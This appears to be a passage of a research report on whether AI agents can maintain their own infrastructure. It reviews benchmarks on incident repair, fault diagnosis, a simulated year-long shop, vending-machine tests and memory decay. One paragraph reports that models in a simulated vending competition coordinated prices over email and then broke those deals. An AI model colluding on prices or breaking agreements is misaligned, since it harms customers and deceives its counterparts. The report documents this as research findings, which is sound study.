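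Fu and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is knowing when to stop. By their own counts, though, incomplete repair seems to be the larger one, since about two-thirds of the failed runs never had the whole fix in place. The two problems overlap, because an agent that declares success after fixing one of two faults has also stopped too early.

Letting a model reason for longer helped little, and much less than moving to a newer model. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled. The uncertainty range for that gain includes zero.

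### Tests of diagnosis alone

In other benchmarks, agents receive recorded data from a failure and only have to identify its cause. They cannot run experiments on the system, but they also avoid disturbing it, and researchers can examine their reasoning more closely.

In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could explain how a cause had produced the symptom. They had injected each fault themselves, so they could trace its effects forward and label every step. Across 500 cases and 11 frontier models, agents named at least one faulty service 76.0% of the time. They connected such a service to the symptom through a verified chain of effects 61.5% of the time, so about a fifth of the answers that named a faulty service lacked a correct explanation. Agents named the exact set of causes only 20.7% of the time.

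The gap between 76.0% and 20.7% matters for upkeep because an agent can earn credit on a lenient diagnosis test by naming only one of several causes. Fixing only that cause usually leaves the system broken, as happened with partial repairs on *Incident-Arena*.

ORCA-bench (Fu and colleagues) adds cases in which nothing is wrong. It has 884 incidents and 195 of these healthy controls, and it varies how specific the initial report is and how many faults occur together. The weakest model tested invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. Healthy controls are especially relevant to an agent running alone, since most of what it looks at will be healthy and an invented cause may lead to a needless repair.

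Even strong models score low under a stricter scoring rule. In May, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for ITBench-AA, a set of 59 diagnosis tasks. An agent scores zero on a task if it misses any true cause, and otherwise loses credit for each healthy component it blames. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%. Newer models may do better, as they did at repair.

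### A different ability, or ordinary debugging?

Clark and colleagues write that SRE needs capabilities "different from coding". An engineer has to combine several kinds of evidence, use specialized tools, and carry out plans whose results appear only while the system is running. On this view, the poor results on hardware and metastable failures reflect a lack of abilities that writing code does not develop.

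A defender of the coding position can reply that the agents' mistakes are familiar from debugging, since programmers also settle on the first plausible cause and stop before checking the fix. Coding agents can also succeed without understanding the problem. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for tracing errors in data systems, cites earlier work on a "Lucky Pass" in software engineering agents, which is similar to a correct diagnosis reached without sound reasoning. The general coding agents also did well on *SREGym*, and *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that simple scaffolds diagnose failures better than hand-crafted diagnosis agents.

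On the disk problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may have failed to use knowledge they already had. Disk diagnostics are standard tools with plenty of public documentation, so both models probably knew about them. Cao and colleagues found that adding one paragraph of instructions greatly improved the checks that Codex wrote. A reminder to consider hardware might have helped in the same way, but *SREGym* does not report such a test. Bainbridge's problem would also remain, because a reminder works only for a kind of failure that somebody has thought of.

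The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra supports the prediction that better models will make fewer of these mistakes. It doesn't show that better coding was the reason, because the newer model may also have had more training on running live systems. The remaining gap may be large. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a database repair test on which human administrators safely fixed 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

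The evidence so far supports only part of the claim in *SREGym*. Missing a disk fault looks like a gap in knowledge or attention, which better models or instructions could close. The more distinctive difficulty is deciding when the evidence is good enough to accept a cause or to declare a system healthy. Coding tasks that come with their own tests give an agent little practice at judging when to declare a system healthy. On *Incident-Arena*, premature declarations still make up about 27% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 32% of Claude Opus 5.5's.

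## Judgment when conditions change and feedback is slow

An agent that declares a repair complete too early can usually find out within minutes by sending the service more requests. Other decisions take weeks to prove right or wrong. Conditions change gradually, and a choice that was sensible in January can become a poor one by June without triggering an alert.

Suppose an agent rents servers from a hosting company that averages one outage a month, and last month there were three. Even if the service has not changed, chance alone produces a month with three or more outages about 8% of the time, or roughly once a year. Moving to another company costs money and may break something, but staying means more outages if the service has declined. Waiting another month would give the agent better evidence, but it would lose income in the meantime if the company really is getting worse. Whatever it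 decides, it will not learn for weeks whether it chose well, and it will never see how the alternative would have turned out.

Judgment under changing conditions and slow feedback is the part of self-maintenance that looks least like coding, where tests return results in seconds. Nobody seems to have tested agents on slow decisions about their own maintenance. The closest evidence comes from agents that run shops and from research tasks that people grade.

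### A simulated year of running a shop

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives language models a simulated online shop to run for 365 days. The catalog holds 98,843 real products from 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. Each product has a year of daily sales history, so demand for fans and hot water bags changes with the seasons. The shop starts with RMB 2,000 in cash (under $300) and a deposit of RMB 1,000, and can list up to 50 products at a time. The simulator wakes the agent every 12 simulated hours, for a total of 730 times. The agent is scored on the shop's value at the end of the year.

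The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the shop immediately buys it from a supplier, and the customer's money arrives up to a week after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews can take just as long. With dispatch and shipping included, the agent may wait 12 days to learn that a product was a bad choice, and by then it has had about two dozen more chances to act.

A supplier may also raise its price by as much as half, stop selling a product, or ship up to four days later than usual. Each problem ends by itself after one to four weeks, but the agent cannot tell in advance when. It has to decide whether to replace the supplier or wait, much like the agent with the unreliable hosting company.

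Shi and colleagues tested eight models, each with two scaffolds and three runs per scaffold. The ReAct scaffold gives the model only the shop's tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning and a longer-term memory. For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop for a simulated year over five real days. A program with fixed rules also ran the shop. Each day it dropped products that had not sold for a week or whose supplier had a problem, and filled the gaps using keywords from a daily market report.

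The table shows some of the results. Activity is the share of wake-ups in which the operator used at least one of the shop's tools, measured over its least active 30 days.

| Operator | Final worth (thousand RMB) | Orders | Orders with a problem | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 12.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 15.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 9.2% | 66.1% |
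| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 10.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35.6 | 1,808 | 11.8% | 31.7% |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 1,605 | 18.0% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 24.0 | 3,398 | 19.1% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReAct | 6.6 | 450 | 14.4% | 30.6% |

The best combination of model and scaffold earned 27.3% of what the people earned, and its three runs differed widely. The fixed rules beat 6 of the 16 combinations. Three people are a small sample, and newer models now exist, but a fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

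The people won mostly because they had nearly three times as many orders. A larger share of their orders had problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, and they paid about five times as much in fines as GPT-5.6 Sol with Hermes. So the gap reflects how well the operators kept finding things to sell as conditions changed, more than how well they dealt with faults.

### Agents that stop intervening

Many of the agents did less as the year went on. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max used the shop's tools in 68% of its wake-ups early in the year and 23% by the end. Checks for supplier problems grew from 14% to 34% of its tool calls. It had largely stopped looking for new products or changing prices, and mostly reacted to what suppliers did.

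In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the shop could not recover. It took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 wake-ups, although it still had useful options.

Doing nothing is sometimes correct, as it was in the *SentinelBench* tasks where the awaited event never happened. But this shop declines if it is neglected, even when nothing breaks, because a product listing loses about half its visibility in the three months after its peak.

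Waking the agent again is the remedy for early stopping on *SentinelBench*, but it is not enough here because *MerchantBench* already wakes its agents twice a day. An agent that neglected its own upkeep in this way would still answer every wake-up, so a monitor that only checked whether it was running would miss the problem.

### Agents that stay busy with a poor policy

Staying active was not enough either. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol was active in nearly every wake-up and made 7,257 tool calls, close to the people's 8,311, but it ended the year with less than a fifth of their money.

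As their cash grew, the people moved to selling more expensive goods. The average purchase price of their products was RMB 43 to 53 in the first three months and RMB 59 to 91 in the last three. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 also had far more money by the end than at the start, but they kept buying at much the same prices.

The people also followed the seasons better. In June, the average product in their shops was in greater demand than 56% of the catalog, and in December and January that figure was above 80%. Since demand for a fixed set of products also rises and falls, Shi and colleagues compared each month's selection with the operator's own mix for the whole year:

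gain = average over months of (*S* − *B*)

Here *S* is the demand percentile of the products on sale that month, and *B* is the percentile that the operator's yearly mix would have had in the same month. The average gives more weight to months with more products on sale. An agent that never changes its selection scores zero, even if its products happen to be in high demand. Runs with a higher gain tended to end with more money, though pricing and cash management also affected the result.

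A single mistaken belief could do damage for most of a year. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 decided that removing weak products would send their customers to the remaining ones. In the simulator each product has its own demand, so every removal lost sales. The shop went from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. No single day's figures would have shown the mistake, but comparing several months might have.

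Agents did sometimes handle slow and indirect consequences well. A new shop's rating starts at 4.0, weighted as 20 orders. A bad review counts as two one-star orders, so an early one lowers the rating to (20 × 4 + 2 × 1)/22, or 3.73. Below 3.8, the simulator cuts demand for every product in the shop by a fifth. Three normal sales, which count as 4.5 stars each, would bring the rating back above 3.8. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol cut prices on products that had caused no trouble, to get more normal sales and restore the rating. It also traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro left such products unchanged after refunds. These are individual runs, so they do not show how often either behavior occurs.

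Defenders of the coding position can point out that the agents hardly used code. Hermes let them write programs that worked with the shop's tools, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used the code tools more than twice. Any of these models could probably have written the fixed-rule program, which would have beaten several of them. As with the checks that Codex wrote for Cao and colleagues, the agents may have fallen short partly because they did not use ability they had. But the fixed rules earned only about a ninth of what the people earned, so to match them an agent would have needed to write a much better program and to notice when its rules stopped working.

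### Vending machines, simulated and real

*MerchantBench* builds on Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor from the testing company Andon Labs. The new test lasts a simulated year, averages results over five runs per model, and adds difficulties such as dishonest suppliers.

Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000 in the year. The best recent result is much lower, but it comes from a competitive version of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The three models could email each other and began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed. Rivals who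 undercut each other earn less than a single seller would, so the gap between $11,182 and $63,000 overstates how poor the models' judgment was.

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real machines. In Project Vend, its collaboration with Anthropic, an agent researched suppliers, set prices, managed stock and handled customers' requests. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase was unprofitable because of accumulated mistakes and exploitable discounts. Results improved in the second phase, after the developers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can tell which changes helped.

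The agents in these deployments had considerable human help. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven machines in company offices, the agents made every business decision but could ask staff to help with ordering and restocking for a fee. In Project Vend, the developers also did some of the adapting that an agent on its own would have to do. They saw that the business was losing money and changed how it worked.

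Some losses in real shops have causes other than slow feedback. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices where the agents started with $1,000 and went broke after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Recognizing those as bad purchases did not require months of data.

### Research tasks without a checkable answer

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included two tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff graded the designs and found none very useful. Press accounts make the result sound worse. Newsroom America writes that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use. Some of the designs could still have been somewhat useful, which would fit METR's rating of Claude Opus 5.5 on this task, "borderline above the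 bar".

In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task probably uses the dataset of rated conceptual arguments on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Both tasks test whether a model can tell good work from bad when no program can check it, though neither involves waiting weeks for a result. A running agent needs this ability whenever it decides what to monitor. Claude Mythos 5 was weak at something similar. METR (2026) found in June that it solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. An agent that tracks the wrong measure of its own health can get worse for months while that measure still looks normal.

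METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise found agents significantly weaker at challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or a model of an adversary. METR's evidence included only eight open-ended challenges, and as Faisal notes, the November update also has few judgment tasks.

### Drift figures that come from a simulation

In the much-cited paper *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) simulated 847 workflows, using assumptions about how models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus behave. When groups of cooperating agents drifted in these simulations, their success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6%, and the drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The paper calls these results projections, not measurements of deployed agents.

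The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorts the simulated systems by a stability index with 12 components, including how often people have to intervene and how often the agents agree. The paper then reports that systems with low scores need more human intervention and have more conflicts.

The index also uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline and counts departures from them as instability. A measure like this would penalize the people who ran the *MerchantBench* shop for changing their products and prices throughout the year, but would rate an agent as stable if it kept the same policy while its surroundings changed.

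### How far this carries over to upkeep

Most upkeep decisions give much faster feedback than a shop does.

| Decision | When the agent can tell whether it was right |
|---|---|
| Restart a crashed process | Within minutes |
| Renew an access key | At the next call |
| Hold a library at an old version | Within minutes for the crash, perhaps months for later conflicts |
| Move to a newer model | After enough work to compare the two |
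| Change hosting company | After months of outages, or none |
| Keep money in reserve | Perhaps only when income falls |

An agent can also speed up some slow decisions with ordinary engineering. Before moving to a newer model, it can run both versions on last month's work and compare the results the same day. It can rent a small server from a second hosting company and record outages at both. Building such comparisons is a bounded programming task, which supports the coding position. But the agent still has to think of making them when nothing seems wrong, and the agents in *MerchantBench* that fell into routine checks had mostly stopped taking that kind of initiative.

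An agent maintaining itself also only has to cover its costs, not match the profits of a skilled person. In *MerchantBench*, every combination of model and scaffold ended the year with, on average, at least twice its starting RMB 3,000. But the shop's accounts leave out the cost of the model calls, which a self-funding agent would have to pay.

The slow decisions are therefore a small part of upkeep, but they may matter disproportionately. An agent can retry a failed restart, but if it spends its reserve on the wrong migration, it may have nothing left for another attempt. The shop results are good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 neglected slow problems when nothing prompted them. They are weaker evidence about how often such neglect would be fatal, because it lowered profits in the simulated shop, whereas an agent's own infrastructure might keep running for years despite it.

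### Whether judgment is improving

People who expect better models to solve this problem have some evidence. On METR's evaluation-design task, every model was "clearly below the bar" a year before Claude Opus 5.5 reached the borderline. On Vending-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro, which had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither comparison gives a growth rate like the one for METR's time horizon, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. *MerchantBench* compares models from a single period, so it cannot show a trend, but it does show that a more powerful model is not always better at this work. DeepSeek-V4-Pro earned less than the lighter DeepSeek-V4-Flash with both scaffolds.

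Progress on checkable work is easier to see. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

The usual explanation is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, works best when a program can check the results. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that this will hold back models' research judgment for a long time. According to that argument, it takes years to see whether a research idea had an impact, so neither human preferences nor simulated research can replace that evidence.

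That argument is weaker for upkeep. Nobody can simulate whether a scientific idea will matter in ten years, but *MerchantBench* simulates a year of delayed refunds and changing demand, and a program computes the final score. A developer could build a similar simulator for servers, suppliers and running costs, and train a model on thousands of simulated years. The simulator's main limitation would be that it contained only the kinds of change its designers had thought of, a problem Bainbridge also saw in training human operators.

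## When the agent is the thing that needs repair

The agents in *MerchantBench* could ruin their shops without damaging themselves. The same is true in tests of site reliability engineering. Clark and colleagues break an online shop, but the agent that investigates keeps its own model, tools and notes throughout. An agent that maintains itself lacks this protection. The failing disk may hold its notes, and the broken tool may be the one it needs for the repair. It may also be using the failed part to judge its own health.

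*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough comparison between an agent repairing itself and a separate agent repairing it. The researchers ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model lasting memory, tools and scheduled wake-ups. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could change any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. The agents often got stuck during setup. When talking to the agent did not solve the problem, the researchers started a coding agent such as Claude Code on the same machine, which usually worked better.

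The comparison is imperfect because the scaffolds differed and Shapira and colleagues give no success rates. Still, it suggests that a coding agent could have fixed many of these faults, as long as it was not itself the broken system.

### Faults an agent can notice and fix

An agent has a good chance of repairing itself when a fault leaves evidence and does not damage the parts that read the evidence and act on it. In *Springdrift*, the agent noticed that its activity totals did not match its records of individual steps. Its written assessment matched the actual bug, which was that the software failed to mark some records as finished. The agent could compare the totals with the step records only because both were still there.

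*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a supervising program that reads another agent's logs and proposes repairs. The supervisor's own diagnostic tool crashed because one function passed another the same argument twice. The supervisor read the error message, named both functions and suggested two fixes. Cruz calls this self-repair, but a person applied the fix. The fault was also easy to notice, since it produced an error message that identified the problem.

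### Faults it cannot notice

A fault in an agent's memory can remove the evidence that anything is wrong. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026. To save money, engineers changed the scaffold to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the scaffold keep doing so at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

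Anthropic later had two models review the faulty change. Given the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This supports the view that upkeep is ordinary coding, since a better model found a fault in a scaffold by reading the code. But the engineers had already identified the change that caused the bug, while an agent with the bug would first have had to suspect that its own memory was faulty.

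Some faults go unnoticed only because nothing measures them. Two of Shapira and colleagues' agents kept storing large email attachments and memory files until the mail server stopped working. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) attributes this to the agents keeping no record of their total storage use while taking actions that were each valid on their own. A short program that checked free disk space would have caught the problem. There is no equally simple check for whether an agent's memory is slowly losing facts.

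### Faults that stop it

Other faults leave no running agent to make the repair. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program will not start if its settings file is invalid. It keeps a copy of the last settings that worked but does not restore it automatically. A person or another program has to run a separate repair command.

Such a mistake can also have no effect at first. If somebody edits the file directly while the agent is running and makes it invalid, OpenClaw logs a warning and keeps using the old settings. It then fails at the next restart, which may be months later. An agent that read its logs could correct the file before the restart, but not afterwards.

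### How an agent's memory decays

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a test of how an agent's memory changes after deployment. In its six scenarios, the agent helps with research, daily life, project decisions, software planning, note-keeping, or travel and shopping. The researchers tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions (single conversations). They planted facts early in the history and asked about them at later checkpoints, and a program marked the answers.

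The benchmark distinguishes four kinds of decay.

- **Compression** is the loss of facts as the agent writes and rewrites its memory. In one run, a user mentioned a favorite cosmetics brand in session 4. As GPT-6 Luna rewrote its summary after each session, the line about the brand drifted toward the end. The summary then outgrew its word limit, the software cut off the end, and the brand was gone by session 35.
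- **Interference** occurs when the fact is still stored but similar entries crowd it out. A user gives a library membership number and later mentions an uncle's and a cousin's, and the agent answers with one of those.
- **Revision** failures involve facts that change. A user moves to a new coworking space, and the agent names an old one.
- **Maintenance** decay follows an operation on the agent itself. AgingBench replaces the model that writes the memory at session 30 and compares the result with a run that had no replacement.

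All four have counterparts in upkeep. An agent's notes might lose the reason for keeping a library at an old version, mix up the settings of two servers, or contain an outdated address.

The table gives losses by session 50 for six of the memory systems, with GPT-6 Luna writing and reading the memory. Compression is the share of facts missing from memory. Interference is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts still stored. Revision is the share of changed facts for which the agent gave an outdated value. Maintenance is the extra share of stored facts lost after GPT-4o mini took over the writing.

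| Memory system | What it keeps | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Every exchange, found by search | 0% | 37 | 54% | No model to replace |
| MemoryOS | Stored pages, topic summaries and a user profile | 0% | 22 | 85% | 0% |
| SimpleMem | Facts that the model extracts, found by search | 0% | 11 | 9% | 0% |
| Self-managed | Notes that the model adds, rewrites and deletes | 9% | 3 | 6% | 18% |
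| Summarize | One summary, rewritten after every session | 56% | 21 | 13% | 24% |
| Consolidating | The latest session and a summary of the rest | 97% | 17 | 4% | −1% |

Systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they often retrieve the wrong fact or an outdated one. Systems that rewrite a short summary track changes better but lose most of the facts that never changed. The agent rarely signals the problem. With Naive RAG, for example, GPT-4o mini seldom declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to another person.

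Zhu and colleagues conclude that no memory system is best against all four kinds of decay. In their results with Claude Haiku 5.5, though, self-managed notes lost no more than 4% on any of the four measures, and SimpleMem lost no more than 6%. For simple facts over 50 sessions, a good design with a recent model nearly solves the problem, even though all six models in the study are smaller or cheaper than their makers' best.

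Some questions stayed hard even without a separate memory system. In 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna had the full history in its context and was asked about values that had changed 30 times. It named the current value 83% of the time, but it gave the correct number of changes only 6% of the time. An agent needs this kind of count to track how often its hosting company has failed. A few lines of ordinary code can keep the count, as long as the agent sets them up before it needs the answer.

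Besides facts, an agent would record lessons about its own upkeep, such as what usually causes a certain crash. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave GPT-5.4 abstract puzzles with their correct solutions and had it write lessons from them, then keep revising those lessons. They used 33 puzzles that the model had solved at least once in ten runs without any memory. After ten rounds of revision, the model failed 13 of them in all ten runs, and its average success rate had fallen from 58.5% to 38.5%.

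Stronger models had the same trouble when a general coding agent had full control of its own memory.

| Model | Without memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the best score is expected, because the best of several noisy scores is partly luck. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower at the end than they would have with no memory. This is some of the better evidence that upkeep is a separate skill, since both are capable coding agents that made their own notes worse. However, Claude Sonnet 5 still gained from its memory, and solving puzzles is different from running a server.

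### Finding where a memory failed

An agent can give the same wrong answer because it never stored a fact properly, stored it but did not find it, or found it and misused it. AgingBench separates these causes by asking the same questions under three conditions.

1. The agent uses its memory as normal, with accuracy *A*₁.
2. The agent keeps its own stored notes, but a perfect search hands it every relevant one, including the misleading ones. Its accuracy is *A*₂.
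3. The agent receives the relevant parts of the original conversations instead of its notes. Its accuracy is *A*₃.

The errors then divide into three parts:

retrieval = *A*₂ − *A*₁

writing = *A*₃ − *A*₂

use = 1 − *A*₃

Suppose an agent scores 60%, 75% and 98%. Of its 40 points of error, 15 come from retrieval, 23 from writing and 2 from use. Zhu and colleagues treat this breakdown as a guide to which part needs repair, not as an exact division of causes.

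In one case, a user's budgeting app worked with ZephyrBank, while an app belonging to someone named Alex worked with StarlingBank. When asked at session 50 which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven memory systems wrongly answered StarlingBank. Three of the six, including Naive RAG, answered correctly once they had a perfect search. The other three needed the original conversations. One of these, Mem0, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

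An agent running alone cannot carry out this test in full, because the perfect search depends on the researchers' answer key. If it has kept the original records, it can approximate the third condition by checking an important note against them. *MemTrace* (2026) describes a mistake that only the original conversation could reveal. After a second visit to a car show was mentioned, a memory system changed the date of the first visit, merging the two events into one.

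### What a stronger model repairs

Zhu and colleagues find that a stronger model improves only the stages it performs. The table shows how often each combination correctly answered questions at session 50 about facts that had never changed.

| Memory | What the model does | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Reads everything | 8% | 94% | 97% |
| Self-managed | Writes, rewrites and reads | 19% | 87% | 92% |
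| Naive RAG | Searches and reads | 58% | 62% | 69% |
| Consolidating | Rewrites and reads | 7% | 2% | 8% |

With Naive RAG, an index selects the passages the model sees, and even a better model cannot use a passage it never receives. The last row shows that a model can still fail when it writes the summary itself. That summary is limited to about 2% of the words it replaces, and no model kept the facts within that limit.

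This complicates any forecast based on model ability alone, but it does not count strongly against the coding view, because the index and the word limit are both software. In the StarlingBank case, Naive RAG would probably have succeeded if it had returned each line together with the one before it, which is a small programming change. AgingBench does not let agents redesign their memory, so it cannot show whether they would realize they needed such a change or make it.

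Replacing the model that maintains the memory can help or harm. When GPT-6 Luna took over self-managed notes from GPT-4o mini, the share of stored facts that survived was 21 percentage points higher than if GPT-4o mini had continued. With the opposite swap, the share was 18 points lower than if GPT-6 Luna had continued. Results varied widely between histories. Swapping models in either direction had little effect on systems that search stored items, such as SimpleMem.

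A newer model can be worse at maintaining an existing memory. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost an extra 64 percentage points of the stored facts when it took over a Consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5. It also lost far more facts than Haiku 4.5 when each maintained this kind of memory from the start, so it applied its own less reliable maintenance to notes that Haiku 4.5 had kept well.

An agent cannot avoid such replacements forever, because providers retire old models. Comparing the two models on last month's work would miss this kind of damage, because both would read the same intact notes. The facts would disappear only as the new model rewrote the notes over the following weeks.

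### Supervisors, backups and staged updates

When engineers can't trust a system to repair itself, the standard practice is to put the means of recovery outside the part that fails. The simplest version is a supervisor that restarts the agent, like the one in *Wactorz*. During *Springdrift*'s 23-day deployment, supervisors handled 714 model-call timeouts and several sub-agent crashes without human intervention.

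A restart is useful only if the agent's work survives it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept the scaffold, the working files and the session record in one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also struggled to tell a scaffold bug from a network fault, because both looked the same from outside. They moved the record out of the container so a new copy of the scaffold can read it and continue from the last event.

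Backups protect against the agent's own mistakes as well as crashes. In one AgingBench run, GPT-4o mini deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving only five. *Springdrift* avoids this by only adding records in normal operation, never altering them, and it works out the current state by replaying them in order. Zhang and colleagues found that agents free to keep original records were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything into lessons. But original records pile up, and the Naive RAG results show how hard it becomes to find the right one.

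A backup also has to be known to work. OpenClaw tests this in a simple way, by saving its trusted copy of the settings only after a successful start. This shows that the agent can start with those settings, but not how well it performs afterward.

Staged updates add a trial period before a change becomes permanent. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent can propose changes to its own instructions. A separate program accepts a change only if there is evidence that it helps and the agent still passes earlier test cases. Accepted changes can still be undone. After its bug, Anthropic also added longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make its agent less capable.

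Such trials detect only what their tests measure. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep its answers short, after weeks of testing had shown no harm. When users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and found that performance fell by 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction four days after release, having spent most of that time discovering the problem.

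| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crashes or hangs | A supervisor restarts it | A cause that is still present after the restart |
| Invalid settings stop it from starting | Another program restores the last working copy | An outside change that makes the old copy fail too |
| An update makes it worse | A trial period and a way back | Harm that is too small or too slow for the tests |
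| Its memory loses or distorts facts | Original records that nobody alters | Facts that the agent never thinks to look up |
| It misjudges its own health | A check that does not rely on the faulty part | Mistakes that the agent and the check share |

The remedies work best against faults that stop an agent, which looked the most dangerous at first, and worst against faults that the agent cannot notice. This is because a supervisor only checks that the process is running, and a backup is restored only when somebody asks for it. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It defines self-healing as recovery from kinds of failure that the designers have listed in advance, and does not assume that every failure can be observed.

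### Whether building the protections is a bounded coding task

Most of this work is limited in scope. A developer can specify a supervisor or a backup routine in a page and test it in an afternoon by killing the process or corrupting a file. Much of it already exists. *Springdrift*, for example, uses Erlang, a programming platform designed for telephone networks, to handle restarts. Agents that finish week-long software projects could probably build these protections if asked.

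Two parts fit the description less well. One is repairing the scaffold when it misbehaves without crashing. This is still debugging, but *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) argues that it is harder than ordinary program repair, because the link between what an agent does and the code or instructions responsible is less explicit. A change that fixes one recurring failure may also cause others.

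The design also goes out of date. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish tasks as it neared the limit of what it could read at once, so they made the scaffold clear the model's context periodically. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this habit, so the fix became "dead weight". An agent that built its own protections would have to review them whenever its model changed.

Agents also show little sign so far of taking on this work unprompted. Shapira and colleagues' agents could have used scheduled wake-ups to plan and continue their own projects, but they rarely did. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, but even after fixing it, the researchers did not see agents use it this way without explicit instructions.

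An agent could even detect its own memory loss. AgingBench repeatedly asks the same questions and compares the replies with a stored answer key. An agent could write such a test for itself while its notes were fresh, and an ordinary program could run it every week and raise an alert when the score fell. That program would be easy to write, but the agent would still have to decide months ahead which facts it will need, and update the answer key whenever one of them changes.

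## Whether coding ability predicts upkeep, and whether training carries over

In two of the three senses, whether upkeep is a "distinct skill" depends on how it relates to coding ability. It is distinct in the dissociation sense if models that code equally well differ at upkeep, and in the transfer sense if training on coding does not improve it. Published scores provide some evidence on dissociation but very little on transfer.

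### Five models with both kinds of score

The best data on any part of upkeep by current models are the repair rates from *Incident-Arena*, where Fu and colleagues gave agents one announced incident at a time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) published Coding Agent Index scores for five of the same models. The table also gives their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of general tests.

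| Model | Coding Agent Index (September 2026) | Intelligence Index (September 2026) | Incidents repaired (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62 | 53 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 53 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60 | 51 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 47 | 37% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 54 | 48 | 26% |

The coding and repair rankings largely agree. The correlation between the two scores is 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be anything from weakly negative to almost perfectly positive. Thirty models with the same correlation would narrow the interval to between 0.59 and 0.89.

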